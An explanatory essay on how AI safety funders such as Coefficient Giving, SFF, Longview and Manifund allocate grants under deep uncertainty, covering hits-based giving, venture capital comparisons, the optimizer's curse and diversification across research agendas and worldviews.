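# How AI safety funders can design grants and decision rights when they cannot tell which work will succeed

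## Who pays for AI safety work, and what can they not know when they decide?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm, whether through misuse or loss of control. It includes technical research on how AI systems behave, policy work, and programmes that train people for both. AI companies do some of this work in-house. Philanthropy pays for most of the rest, and most of that money comes from a few funders. These funders have to choose among projects without knowing which will succeed, and for some projects they cannot tell whether success would make the world safer.

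AI safety funding was small until recently. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that the field's largest funder supports, reports in its guide *Grantmaking for AI safety* that donors gave about $9 million in 2017. The largest funder now commits that much every three or four days, at its 2026 pace.

### The funders and their money

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety work by a wide margin. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, supply most of its money through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's staff find most grantees through their own research, and its grants range from $12,000 to $160 million.

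Longview Philanthropy mainly advises wealthy people. It designs giving strategies, recommends grants and runs private funds for donors who give more than $100,000. It sends reports on those funds only to the donors, and *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* explains that this lets Longview back riskier or confidential projects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began in 2019 with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Part-time evaluators, rather than a standing team of grantmakers, value the applications separately, and a procedure called the S-process turns their valuations into one set of grants. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, looks for its own grantees and does not answer most unsolicited proposals. Its AI work covers misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them.

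The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) worked at a much smaller scale. Since 2017 it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, an average of a little over $40,000, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. Its managers worked part-time and spent most of their week on the kind of work they funded. They closed the fund in August 2026, as *Closing the LTFF* recounts, and the Transformative AI Fund took over much of its grantmaking. Manifund is a public website where anyone can post a proposal. Donors fund projects there directly or give a budget to a regrantor, who grants it at their own discretion.

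The OpenAI Foundation is the newcomer among these funders and holds a 26 percent stake in the AI company OpenAI. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) valued the stake at around $130 billion. The foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026 across health, AI and community programmes. As of 1 November 2026, it had not published a list of its AI safety grants or opened a way to apply for one.

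The table takes its figures from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), whose compiler warns that many are best guesses.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | 2025: sum of two public grant lists. 2026: funder's forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | AI safety only. 2026: Manifund's estimate |
| Longview | $60M | $200M | 2025: a staff member's post ("over"). 2026: target in hiring material since withdrawn |
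| SFF | $35M | $64M | SFF's totals. 2026 leaves out three small rounds still undecided |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | 2025: a forum page. 2026: the funder's ceiling for all its causes |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Own records. 2026: extrapolation from ten months |
| LTFF and successor | $1.2M | $4M | 2025: public grants database. 2026: estimate from the $3.7M left at closure |

The OpenAI Foundation's number is the least certain. It rests largely on a June 2026 statement that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", a programme that also covers biological threats and the effects of AI on young people. The zero for 2025 excludes the $40.5 million that, as Observer reported, the Foundation gave to 208 community nonprofits that year.

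Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient is some $58 million higher than the $351 million given in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), because the two totals count different things. Coefficient counted what it committed to "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding", while Manifund added up everything on the public lists of two funds. The Navigating Transformative AI Fund ($324.3 million) also pays for governance and policy work, according to Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund*. The second fund ($85 million), described in Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, covers work outside the dedicated AI and biosecurity funds, some of which may have little to do with AI. Including this extra work raises Manifund's total, while gaps in the public lists lower it. Grants also move between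 years. The second fund's 2025 total, for example, fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks.

Coefficient Giving privately gave 80,000 Hours a figure of "over $400 million", so the wider total is probably about right for AI safety in a broad sense. The narrower series is better for measuring growth because it keeps one definition. It rises from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, more than in all of 2025.

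AI safety funding depends heavily on one institution, Coefficient. Among the thirteen funders that Manifund lists, it made about 72 percent of the 2025 giving with a known figure, and would make a little over half of 2026's. These shares are rough because some funders give through others, so the same dollar can be counted twice.

### One grant from first contact to renewal

Suppose a Coefficient grantmaker hears about a small American research nonprofit. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* sets out what usually follows.

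The grantmaker, whom Coefficient calls the investigator, talks to the nonprofit's leaders and writes a short note for a manager or another senior colleague. If that colleague thinks the project is promising, the investigator begins a full investigation, which typically lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time. The applicant explains the work, the obstacles it expects and what it would do with grants of different sizes. The investigator also looks for people with less reason to flatter the project, such as former colleagues of the founders or neutral experts.

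Next the investigator writes a fuller case, and senior staff approve or reject it, often within one or two weeks. Coefficient is legally an adviser at this point and in most cases cannot pay the grant itself. It recommends the grant to an organization that can, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and that organization does the legal checks. In 2024 the median American nonprofit then waited 22 days for its money, and the median foreign university waited 76 days.

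The paying body therefore formally holds the decision right, meaning the recognised power to approve, block, size or end a grant. In practice the investigator and the senior approvers decide, using the donors' money and working within priorities that the donors accept. The paying body may refuse a grant, but over 99.5 percent of the grants that Coefficient's staff had approved received funding, and most of the exceptions came at the grantee's request.

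After payment, the investigator usually checks in about every six months, by phone or with a form. Coefficient does not ask for formal written reports by default. As the grant nears its end, Coefficient investigates again to assess progress and the case for more money. Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, received $68 million over three years in one such renewal, more than double what it had received in the previous four years.

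Coefficient Giving has sped up its process since it wrote that description, partly because grantmakers are in short supply. It says a typical grant now needs active sign-off from one person besides the investigator. It approved $10 million for an institute meant to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after the first conversation.

AI safety grantmakers mostly rely on personal heuristics, gut feeling, talks with peers and the outcomes of similar grants, according to an 80,000 Hours guide that draws on interviews with Coefficient staff. They estimate pieces of a problem, such as how many people will attend a conference or whether a bill will get through Congress, but seldom estimate the value of the whole grant.

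### Risk, uncertainty and deep ignorance

The economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), helps explain why. Under risk, the decision-maker knows the odds, either from the structure of the situation (a fair die) or from a long record of similar cases (fire insurance). Under uncertainty, the decision-maker has no such record and has to guess.

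AI safety funders do face some risks in Knight's sense, meaning uncertainties whose probabilities can be measured. For example, based on a long run of past grants, the chance that an approved Coefficient grant will be paid is above 99.5 percent. But that is an administrative question, and funders rarely have a comparable record for questions about the research itself.

Funders cannot be sure when powerful AI will arrive. In 2016 Open Philanthropy estimated at least a 10 percent chance that AI would bring changes as large as the Industrial Revolution within 20 years. This was a judgement, since there were no past AI revolutions to count. Berger and Oehlsen recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that the estimate felt bold at the time, and they think it now looks accurate or even conservative. Such a guess is still useful because colleagues can argue about it and revise it when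 new evidence appears.

Deep ignorance is a more severe state, in which a decision-maker cannot give trustworthy probabilities to the outcomes of a choice, or cannot list the outcomes at all. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance programme, described the first form in 2020, in a passage that Berger and Oehlsen quote. Tighter regulation in America and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might raise it by giving the lead to states with lower safety standards. Faster AI development might improve politics through economic growth, or it might leave too little time to build safeguards. An estimate of 50 percent on such a question is a poor basis for a $10 million grant, because one good essay could move it to 30 or 70 percent. Some decision theorists nonetheless hold that a rational person must act as if they had assigned probabilities.

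The second form, in which the list of outcomes is incomplete, appears in a statement OpenAI made when it gave $7.5 million to a British fund for alignment research (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, the company said progress may depend on breakthroughs that "change the shape of the alignment problem". Funders cannot assign odds to such breakthroughs because nobody has described them yet.

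### Three things a funder may not know

A research grant reduces risk from AI only if the project yields knowledge, someone with influence uses that knowledge, and that use does more good than harm. Each of these can be unknown when the funder decides.

Like other research funders, AI safety funders cannot know in advance whether a project will yield knowledge. The mathematicians' institute may produce new theory or find that the important problems do not suit mathematicians. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, an alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Resolution was new, so Coefficient could examine Irving's record but not the organisation's.

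Whether anyone will use the results is harder to foresee because it depends on outsiders. One Manifund regrantor's project produced a dataset of hazardous knowledge in chemistry, biology and cybersecurity. According to *Regranting in 2026* (2026), it became the standard test for researchers who try to make models forget such material. Other results appear to conflict. Open Philanthropy had supported the groups behind two papers on whether language models help people make biological weapons. One found that the models could help people with little laboratory training develop new pathogens, while the other found no substantial increase in the risk of an attack. Berger and Oehlsen note that the studies looked at somewhat different conditions, but a legislator could still cite whichever one supported their position.

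The third unknown is whether a project would do good or harm, which is called sign uncertainty. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, uses the best-known case, Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, to show how hard it is to agree. Critics say the money helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up a dangerous technology. Defenders reply that without the grant OpenAI would have raised money from others, or slightly earlier than it did, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy a say in how the company treated safety. The two sides disagree about the grant's counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happened with the grant and what would have happened without it, and nobody can observe the latter.

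The OpenAI grant is not an isolated case. According to Manifund, SFF's organisers asked a panel of outside groups in 2026 for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose balance of good and harm was "in live debate". That round ended with 115 recommended grants. Some grantmakers also told 80,000 Hours that they regret grants they consider harmful, including some for advocacy that provoked a political backlash and for weak research that discredited a promising approach.

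A little algebra shows why the third unknown differs from the other two. Let *k* be the chance that the project yields knowledge, *u* the chance that someone then uses it, and *q* the chance that the use helps. If help is worth *B* and harm costs *H*, the expected value of the project is

*k* × *u* × [*q* × *B* − (1 − *q*) × *H*].

With the invented values *k* = 0.5, *u* = 0.4, and *B* and *H* both 100, the project is worth +4 if *q* is 0.6 and −4 if *q* is 0.4. Better research or wider use raises *k* or *u*, which increases both the gain from a good project and the harm from a bad one. So a funder who judges only how good the team is and how large its audience is may be picking the projects that would do the most damage if they turn out to be the wrong kind.

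### Why feedback is poor

Funders in many fields start out just as ignorant and learn from results. AI safety funders learn slowly.

AI safety funders want to prevent a catastrophe that has not happened and that might leave nobody alive to learn from it. They can learn little from a year without one, because it could mean that the grants worked or that the danger never existed. Campos and Schiff contrast this with the environmental movement, which can measure water quality, wildlife and carbon dioxide. AI safety funders rely on indirect indicators, and their choice of indicator depends on the strategy they are testing. If a former grantee takes a job at the AI company Anthropic, a funder who thinks safety-minded companies reduce risk counts it as a success, while one who thinks they speed up the AI race counts it as a loss.

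Even the indirect signs take years to appear. Manifund regrantors gave $38,000 in 2023 and 2024 to ChinaTalk, then a part-time publication on China and technology with a budget of $35,000 a year. *Regranting in 2026* reports that it now has five full-time staff and influential readers. This is good evidence that ChinaTalk grew, but only weak evidence that it reduced risk from AI. Check-ins every six months come too early to show more than whether the work is going to plan. Grantees also have reason to present themselves well to the people who decide on their renewal. Public accounts are patchy too. The LTFF's last narrative report on its grants covered the period only up to March 2024, more than two years before the fund closed.

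ChinaTalk also shows how hard it is to divide credit among funders. Manifund funded it first, when $38,000 was more than ChinaTalk's annual budget, so Manifund has a fairly strong claim to have made a difference. Emergent Ventures (another grant programme), Macroscopic and Coefficient have all funded it since, and it is unclear how much credit each of them deserves. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, the announcement of a shared database for funders, notes that outsiders often cannot find out whether a project still needs money.

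Approvals from several funders are often not independent judgements. Moskovitz, the main source of Coefficient's money, also funded $29 million of SFF's $63 million main round in 2026. An LTFF chair once joined Open Philanthropy's staff while still chairing the fund, and *EA Funds organisational update* reports that both organisations planned to reduce this overlap. Caleb Parikh, who led the LTFF until it closed, now advises its successor and evaluates applications for Lightcone Commons, a new pooled platform that draws on money from both Tallinn and Moskovitz. People who share donors, colleagues and reading are likely to make the same mistakes, so approval from four funders may be closer to one independent judgement than to four.

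## Why fund projects that will probably fail?

The largest AI safety funder decided years ago to also fund projects without solid evidence behind them. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, argued for hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that will probably fail, in the expectation that a few large successes will make up for the failures. He was willing to back work with a more than 90 percent chance of failure if its expected value was high enough. The organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, still defends the approach on its website.

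### The case for hits

To find a grant's expected value, a funder multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Karnofsky compared two imaginary grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths, and the other would have a 90 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 percent chance of preventing 5,000. Both have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented, so a funder who cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer one over the other.

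That makes risk acceptable, but to favour risky grants, a funder also needs some reason to think they are better than the safe ones on offer. Karnofsky gave three such reasons.

His first reason was historical. The Rockefeller Foundation funded research on crop yields in poor countries, and many people credit that research with starting the Green Revolution and saving over a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick, a feminist philanthropist, was by one author's account the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. Conservative donors changed the American legal profession by funding long-term legal projects whose success they could not predict. His second reason was that philanthropists need neither profits nor wide public approval, so they can support ideas that companies and governments avoid. His third was that venture capitalists, who invest in young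 companies, already make their money from a few big winners.

The history is weaker evidence than it looks, because people remember the hits and forget the failures. Karnofsky raised this problem himself. He replied that his examples came from a small pool, since each donor would have been on a short list of prominent philanthropists interested in the issue. But a small pool of donors doesn't show how many projects failed for each success. At a 2017 event held by GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, he said he was sure there were lots of failures, but he gave no count. He also warned that he had chosen the examples for the size of their effects, whether or not the effects were good. AI safety funders have to consider whether the effects would be good, because some of their projects could do harm.

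Karnofsky then dropped the usual rules of careful grantmaking that would have ruled out the biggest hits. He did not require strong evidence, because evidence takes time and money to produce, and an idea with strong evidence probably has other funders already. He did not defer to experts either, since some of the best grants might pay for work that later changes experts' minds, though he would still have worried if no expert agreed with him. He also accepted controversy, because he thought the pill was so controversial that governments and other funders neglected the research, which left room for McCormick.

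Two of the other rules are more uncomfortable to relax. Karnofsky gave conflicts of interest less weight than many funders would. His interest in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, had led him to befriend and live with people who shared it. If he had barred friends from advising him or applying for money, he would have lost some of the opinions he valued most. He also accepted that outsiders would often think Open Philanthropy overconfident and underinformed, and that there was a real risk they would be right.

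He kept several demanding rules. Staff should look for problems that are important, neglected and possible to make progress on. They should consider a project's best and worst plausible results, and base their caution on the worst. They should know a field deeply or rely on someone who does. They should find out what other funders are doing, because others may have rejected a promising unfunded idea for good reasons. They should tell whoever makes the decision about their personal connections, and look for the best arguments against a grant.

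Looking weak to outsiders doesn't make a project likely to be a hit, because most projects that look weak are weak. Karnofsky may well be right that a future hit will often look weak, but funders need some other way to recognise hits, and he wrote that they are "rare and probably hard to predict".

### The arithmetic of rare successes

Suppose each grant has a 5 percent chance of a payoff worth 100 times its cost, and otherwise achieves nothing. On average, each dollar does $5 worth of good. Yet if a funder makes 20 independent grants, there is a 36 percent chance that all of them will fail (0.95 to the 20th power). With 60 grants, that chance falls to 5 percent. A funder who gives up after 20 straight failures would abandon an excellent strategy more than a third of the time.

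If the true chance of a hit is instead 0.5 percent, the strategy destroys value, but the funder will notice little difference because nearly everything fails in both cases.

| | 5% chance of a hit | 0.5% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| Average good done per dollar | $5.00 | $0.50 |
| Chance that 20 grants all fail | 36% | 90% |
| Chance that 60 grants all fail | 5% | 74% |

If a success is worth 100 times what the project cost, the project needs a 1 percent chance of success to break even. A grantmaker might reasonably call a project a long shot whether its chance was 5 percent or 0.5 percent, but the average return is $5 per dollar at 5 percent and 50 cents at 0.5 percent, so the case for funding it depends on which estimate is right. The size of the payoff matters just as much. If the chance is 5 percent but a success is worth only 10 times the project's cost, the average return is also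 50 cents per dollar.

If the project also has a 4 percent chance of doing as much damage as a hit does good, the average return drops from $5 to $1, which only breaks even. The figures in the table are also based on the assumption that each grant succeeds or fails independently of the others, but grants that rely on the same mistaken idea will fail together.

### What venture capitalists earn, and how they know

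Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, tested the comparison with venture capital using data on American start-ups that received their first early-stage venture money between 1985 and 2009. About 55 percent ended at a loss. Only 6 percent returned more than five times the money invested, and those few produced about half of the total gross return. The economists had to guess the value of many exits, but a wide range of guesses gave much the same pattern.

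They also had records from one successful firm, whose partners scored each company when they first invested in it. The correlation between those scores and the eventual returns was 0.1, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The companies that did extremely well had received much the same scores as those that failed or did modestly. The records cover only companies the firm funded, so the partners may have been better at rejecting bad proposals than at ranking good ones. Still, this is good evidence that an investor can do well without knowing which of its choices will pay off.

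These returns are much less extreme than the ones in the arithmetic above. Sequoia Capital famously invested $12.5 million in Google in 1999, and its stake was worth 320 times as much by the time it sold in 2005. But a return above five times was enough to put a company in the top 6 percent. The other half of the gross return came from companies that returned five times their cost or less, so middling results matter a great deal even in venture capital.

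A more serious problem is that venture capitalists get information that AI safety funders don't. When a start-up needs more money, new investors put a price on it. If it is later sold or listed on a stock exchange, its backers learn what their stake was worth in dollars. Kerr and colleagues think this information is central to how venture capital works. In their example, a project costs $110 and has a 1 percent chance of being worth $10,000. Its expected value is $100, so an investor who has to commit all the money at once should refuse.

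Suppose the investor can first run a test. One time in ten the test comes out well, and the project's chance of success rises to 10 percent. The project is then worth $1,000 on average and still costs $110, for a gain of $890. That gain comes only one time in ten, so the test is worth running if it costs less than $89. The bad bet becomes a good one because the investor can stop if the test goes badly. Some of the best venture firms abandon projects at among the highest rates.

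AI safety funders can also stop after a first grant, but they have much less evidence to guide that decision. Nobody offers to buy a half-finished alignment method, and no sale shows what a finished one is worth, even if an AI company adopts it. A foundation with one loyal donor can also keep choosing badly for decades, while a venture firm that did so would lose money and eventually its investors.

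Venture capitalists have been wary of fields where it is expensive to find out whether an idea works. They invested heavily in biofuels and solar technology for a short time, then mostly stopped funding new ways to produce renewable energy, because those companies had to build large plants to test their technology. Biotechnology is slow and expensive too, but it attracts far more venture money, partly because drug companies will buy a promising result long before there is a finished drug. AI safety has no such buyers, so in this respect it is closer to renewable energy. The investors whose success inspired hits-based giving might well avoid AI safety if they needed to make a profit from it.

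### Why the best-looking projects disappoint

Even a funder with unbiased estimates should expect to be disappointed by the projects it picks. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* and worked out how large it is.

A funder who picks the project with the highest estimated value will tend to overestimate it, because the highest estimate often includes an error in the project's favor. Suppose three projects are all worth exactly zero, and the funder's estimates are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of 1. The highest estimate will be 0.85 too high on average. With ten projects the average overestimate is 1.54, and with thirty it is about 2.

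*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the same thing happens when the projects differ in value. The project the funder picked has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best project, and a true value no higher. Its estimate minus its true value is therefore at least as large. Because the estimates are unbiased, this difference averages zero for the truly best project, so it averages zero or more for the picked one.

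The curse weakens when projects differ a lot. If the three true values are one standard deviation apart, the funder picks the best project 73 percent of the time and overestimates its choice by 0.54 on average. The original paper gave the average overestimate as 0.22, but Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected it after finding an error in their simulation. The curse therefore weakens less than early readers would have thought.

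Noise makes the curse worse: doubling the size of the errors in the first example doubles the overestimate. When some estimates are noisier than others, the noisy ones are also overrepresented at the top of the ranking, because a large error can lift a mediocre project above a good one. This is a problem for hits-based giving, which sends funders towards the projects they know least about. The curse also affects funders who don't use numbers. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) points out that an informal comparison of funding options also involves uncertain judgements, possible bias and a search for the best.

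Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards what the funder would have expected before looking at the project. If true values and errors both follow a bell curve, the formula is

revised estimate = *w* × estimate + (1 − *w*) × prior average, with *w* = *s*² ÷ (*s*² + *e*²).

Here *s* is the spread of true values among projects of this kind, and *e* is the typical error in the funder's estimate. The larger *e* is, the smaller *w* becomes and the less the estimate counts.

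In this invented example, a funder compares two proposals from a pool in which the average project does $1 of good per dollar and *s* is 2. One would repeat a training course. The funder estimates its value at 4, with a typical error of 1, so *w* is 0.8 and the revised estimate is 3.4. The other is a new research agenda. The funder estimates its value at 10, with a typical error of 6, so *w* is 0.1 and the revised estimate is 1.9. The research agenda initially looked more than twice as good as the course, but its revised estimate is only a little over half the course's. It would have needed an initial estimate above 25 to rank above the course.

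Karnofsky argued for this kind of correction five years before he wrote about hits and defended grants with little clear evidence behind them. In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), he wrote that rough estimates of expected value should be lowered, and that most people who try to do this don't lower them nearly enough. He said GiveWell generally preferred strong evidence that a donation does a lot of good to weak evidence that it does far more.

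The two positions are compatible if the true values of risky projects vary enormously. Raising *s* from 2 to 20 for new research agendas increases the revised estimate for the agenda above from 1.9 to about 9.3. The Green Revolution suggests that some philanthropic projects are hundreds of times better than others. But I don't think anyone knows what *s* is for AI safety research, and whether the course or the research agenda should get the money depends on it. Ben-Haim raises the same difficulty for the method in general, asking where the decision-maker is supposed to get these distributions.

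The bell curve is also a poor fit for hits, which lie far outside the normal range. It may be more useful to ask how good a grantmaker's judgement has to be. Suppose one proposal in 200 would become a hit if funded. A funder who approves proposals at random gets the 0.5 percent portfolio in the table. To reach the 1 percent break-even point, the funder has to be about twice as likely to approve a future hit as a future failure, which sounds achievable for a well-informed grantmaker. To get the 5 percent portfolio, the funder has to be about ten times as likely. That standard is demanding, and the venture firm's scores give little reason to expect funders to meet it.

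### Telling a sound portfolio from a bad one

If a good portfolio and a bad one both consist mostly of failures, an outsider can't judge either by its failure rate. Counting hits works better, given enough grants. Sixty failures in a row are 16 times as likely when the chance of a hit is 0.5 percent as when it is 5 percent. Twenty in a row are only two and a half times as likely, which settles little. A fund with as many grants as the Long-Term Future Fund's 820 would expect about 41 hits at 5 percent and about four at 0.5 percent, and nobody would confuse those two results if everyone agreed on what a hit was. (How AI safety grants have actually turned out is a separate question.)

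Small portfolios can also make a bad funder look good. If each grant has a 0.5 percent chance of a hit, a funder who makes 60 grants has a 26 percent chance of at least one. A single hit returns 100 times the cost of one grant, which more than pays for all 60. About a quarter of bad funders would therefore seem to have made a profit, and could point to a success that seemed to justify all their grants.

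Some critics have asked for a count of how many grants succeed. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposed a study of Open Philanthropy's grants and offered $1,500 to get it done. Who does the counting also matters, because a funder who defines success after seeing the results can nearly always find some. *Effective altruism is self-recommending* argues that bad programmes benefit most from being able to adjust their own accounts.

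Defenders of hits-based giving reply that we can learn a lot from a funder's conduct before it has any hits. Karnofsky distinguished a "hits-based mentality" from the arrogance of a funder that is certain it is right, jumps to conclusions and may think that good ends excuse deception. A sound funder admits its doubts, works hard to understand the case against its ideas and behaves honestly even when a lie might help. Karnofsky also told the GiveWell audience that before making a grant, staff had to write down their predictions, with probabilities, and ways the grant could go wrong. Open Philanthropy later checked such predictions and published statistics on their accuracy.

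This is a good reply to the charge that hits-based funders can excuse anything. A funder who gave a new organisation a 90 percent chance of hiring four researchers in its first year can find out within a year that it was wrong. But the reply doesn't address the hardest part of the problem, which is judging research directions. Two funders could be equally honest, well-read and good at predicting hiring, yet one could choose directions with a 5 percent chance of mattering while the other chose directions with a 0.5 percent chance. Their conduct and short-term forecasts wouldn't reveal the difference.

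A funder could also write down in advance what would count as a hit and when it should be visible, so that nobody can later relabel a modest success as one. Another useful habit would be to follow the proposals it rejected. The venture firm Bessemer publishes a list of companies it turned down, including Google, mostly as a joke at its own expense. A philanthropic funder could use such a list to test its judgement. Its judgement is adding nothing if rejected projects that found money elsewhere do as well as the ones it funded.

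### Good grants in the middle

Alexander Berger, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, has since changed his mind about how much risk the best grants involve. He recalled in Stanford Social Innovation Review that he had expected them to form a "barbell", with safe grants to well-studied programmes at one end and long shots at the other. Funders could measure the results of the safe grants and improve, while the enormous potential of the long shots would make up for the lack of feedback. He had planned to avoid the middle, which seemed to carry some risk and provide poor feedback without the huge payoff.

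Berger now thinks a funder can find excellent grants anywhere on that range. His evidence comes from other funders' long record in global health research and from Coefficient's own results in policy, especially housing. In 2015 Open Philanthropy began supporting campaigners who wanted American cities to allow more homes. One grant let Brian Hanlon, a Forest Service employee and volunteer campaigner, work on the cause full-time. He went on to found California YIMBY, which helped win a state law allowing apartment buildings near frequent public transport. Berger believes that grants like these can compete with some of the best global health charities.

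The optimizer's curse, which Berger doesn't mention in that essay, is another reason to expect good grants in the middle. A funder can estimate the value of a policy campaign less precisely than that of malaria nets, but usually more precisely than that of a new theory of AI alignment. Correcting for noise then removes less of the campaign's apparent value than of the theory's, as with the training course above.

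Berger is not against taking risks. Some of his organisation's biggest regrets are neglected fields that it entered too late, such as lead poisoning. He also describes Open Philanthropy's risky bet on funding pandemic preparedness work, which COVID-19 later partly tested. The work led to some meaningful achievements, he writes, but the world's response to the pandemic was still "deeply suboptimal", and most of the reforms it called for haven't happened.

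It's less clear how far Berger's revision applies to AI safety, which he presents as an early bet that paid off. His main example is MATS, a research training programme that Open Philanthropy first supported in 2019, before it had that name. It has trained hundreds of people, and over 80 percent of them went on to work in AI safety and security. A funder could have predicted with some confidence that a well-run programme would produce trained researchers. It is much less likely that their research will help to prevent a catastrophe. Many AI safety grants have a fairly predictable first step and a very uncertain last one, and hits-based giving is a reason to accept failure only at the last step. If a training programme can't fill its places or its graduates can't find work, the funder should treat that as an ordinary failure and ask what went wrong.

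## How widely should a funder spread its money?

Hits-based giving works much less well when grants fail together. If sixty independent grants each have a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is only about 5 percent. But many AI safety grants depend on the same idea. If forty teams study one method for reading the inner workings of AI models, and that method turns out to be useless on the most capable models, all forty grants fail. Spreading money protects a funder only if the projects would fail for different reasons.

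### How shared assumptions change the odds

Suppose each research agenda has a 50 percent chance of being sterile, meaning that no grant in it can succeed. If the agenda is fertile, each grant in it has a 5 percent chance of success.

Suppose each agenda has a 50 percent chance of being unworkable, independently of the others, and each grant in a workable agenda has an independent 5 percent chance of success. If a funder makes 60 grants in one agenda, the chance that they all fail is 52 percent (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95⁶⁰). If the funder splits them evenly between two agendas, each group of 30 has a 61 percent chance of failing completely, and the chance that both do is 37 percent. With four agendas, the chance that all 60 grants fail drops to 29 percent.

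| 60 grants spread over | Expected successes | Chance that all fail | Chance of three or more successes in one agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agenda | 1.5 | 52% | 29% |
| Two agendas | 1.5 | 37% | 18% |
| Four agendas | 1.5 | 29% | 7% |

The expected number of successes is the same in every row. The funder with one agenda gets no successes about half the time, and averages three when the agenda is fertile. The funder with four agendas gets one or two successes more often.

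Adding agendas protects the funder better than adding grants to the same agenda. If the funder doubled its grants in the single agenda to 120, the chance of total failure would fall only from 52 to 50 percent. The first four agendas provide most of the protection, so dividing the money much further gains little. With sixty agendas of one grant each, the chance of total failure would still be 22 percent.

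### When a donor who wants the most good should care

If every success does the same amount of good and the amounts add up, a donor who cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer one row of the table over another. A risk-averse donor might still want to avoid total failure.

The donor should care how widely the money is spread if a second success is worth less than the first. For example, if any one reliable way of detecting a deceptive AI model would be enough, the donor wants to maximize the chance of at least one success. That chance is 48 percent with one agenda and 71 percent with four.

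Concentrating money works better if successes build on each other. A theory may be useless until three separate results fit together, and the last column of the table shows that funding one agenda is then about four times as likely to deliver as funding four. So a funder needs to judge whether the results it hopes for would substitute for or build on one another before it decides how widely to spread its money.

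Spreading money also lowers the expected number of successes when the additional agendas are worse. If the second of two agendas has a 70 percent chance of being sterile, an even split lowers expected successes from 1.5 to 1.2 and the chance of total failure only from 52 to 46 percent. Giving up a fifth of the expected successes for that small a reduction in risk is a bad trade unless the first success matters far more than the rest.

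Spreading money also helps funders learn whether their judgement is good. If each grant has a 5 percent chance of success under a good funder and a 0.5 percent chance under a bad one, sixty failures in a row are strong evidence of bad judgement, provided the grants are independent. If all sixty grants went to one agenda that may have been incapable of producing a success, the bad funder is less than twice as likely as the good one to get that result, and can plausibly blame the agenda. With the grants spread over four such agendas, the bad funder is three times as likely to get it. That is still weak evidence, but the funder would now have to blame all four agendas, which is less plausible.

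### Spreading across worldviews

Open Philanthropy faced a larger version of this choice when it decided whether to put everything into one cause. It chose worldview diversification, which means dividing a budget among several sets of values and assumptions instead of giving it all to the most likely one. Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016) begins with the case against this approach.

GiveWell estimated that its top charity could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns to free hens from cages improved hens' lives by the equivalent of one extra year for each cent spent. The campaigns therefore do 10,000 times as much good per dollar if a hen's year matters as much as a human's, and none if hens don't matter. With a range this wide, the two are unlikely to be about equally good, so one worldview is probably far better than the others.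 A donor who wants to do the most good should apparently bet on that worldview, even if it has only a small chance of being right.

Karnofsky rejected that conclusion for funders who find several worldviews highly plausible and expect strongly diminishing returns from putting all their money behind one. He roughly guessed that, beyond a certain point, spending ten times as much on causes such as farm animal welfare or AI risk would do only about twice as much good.

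He gave the example of ten worldviews, one of which is five times as good as each of the others. Suppose a tenth of the budget does 1 unit of good in an ordinary worldview and 5 units in the best one, and that spending ten times as much on a worldview only doubles the good. Putting the whole budget into the best worldview then does 10 units of good, while an even split does 14 (5 from the best and 9 from the rest). The even split does more good as long as the best worldview is less than nine times as good as each of the others.

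If Karnofsky's rule of thumb holds at every scale, the funder does the most good by giving 53 percent of the budget to the best worldview and about 5 percent to each of the others, for a total of 15.7 units. This is better than an even split, which Karnofsky didn't recommend. A funder can therefore put much of its budget into its favourite worldview and still gain from spreading the rest.

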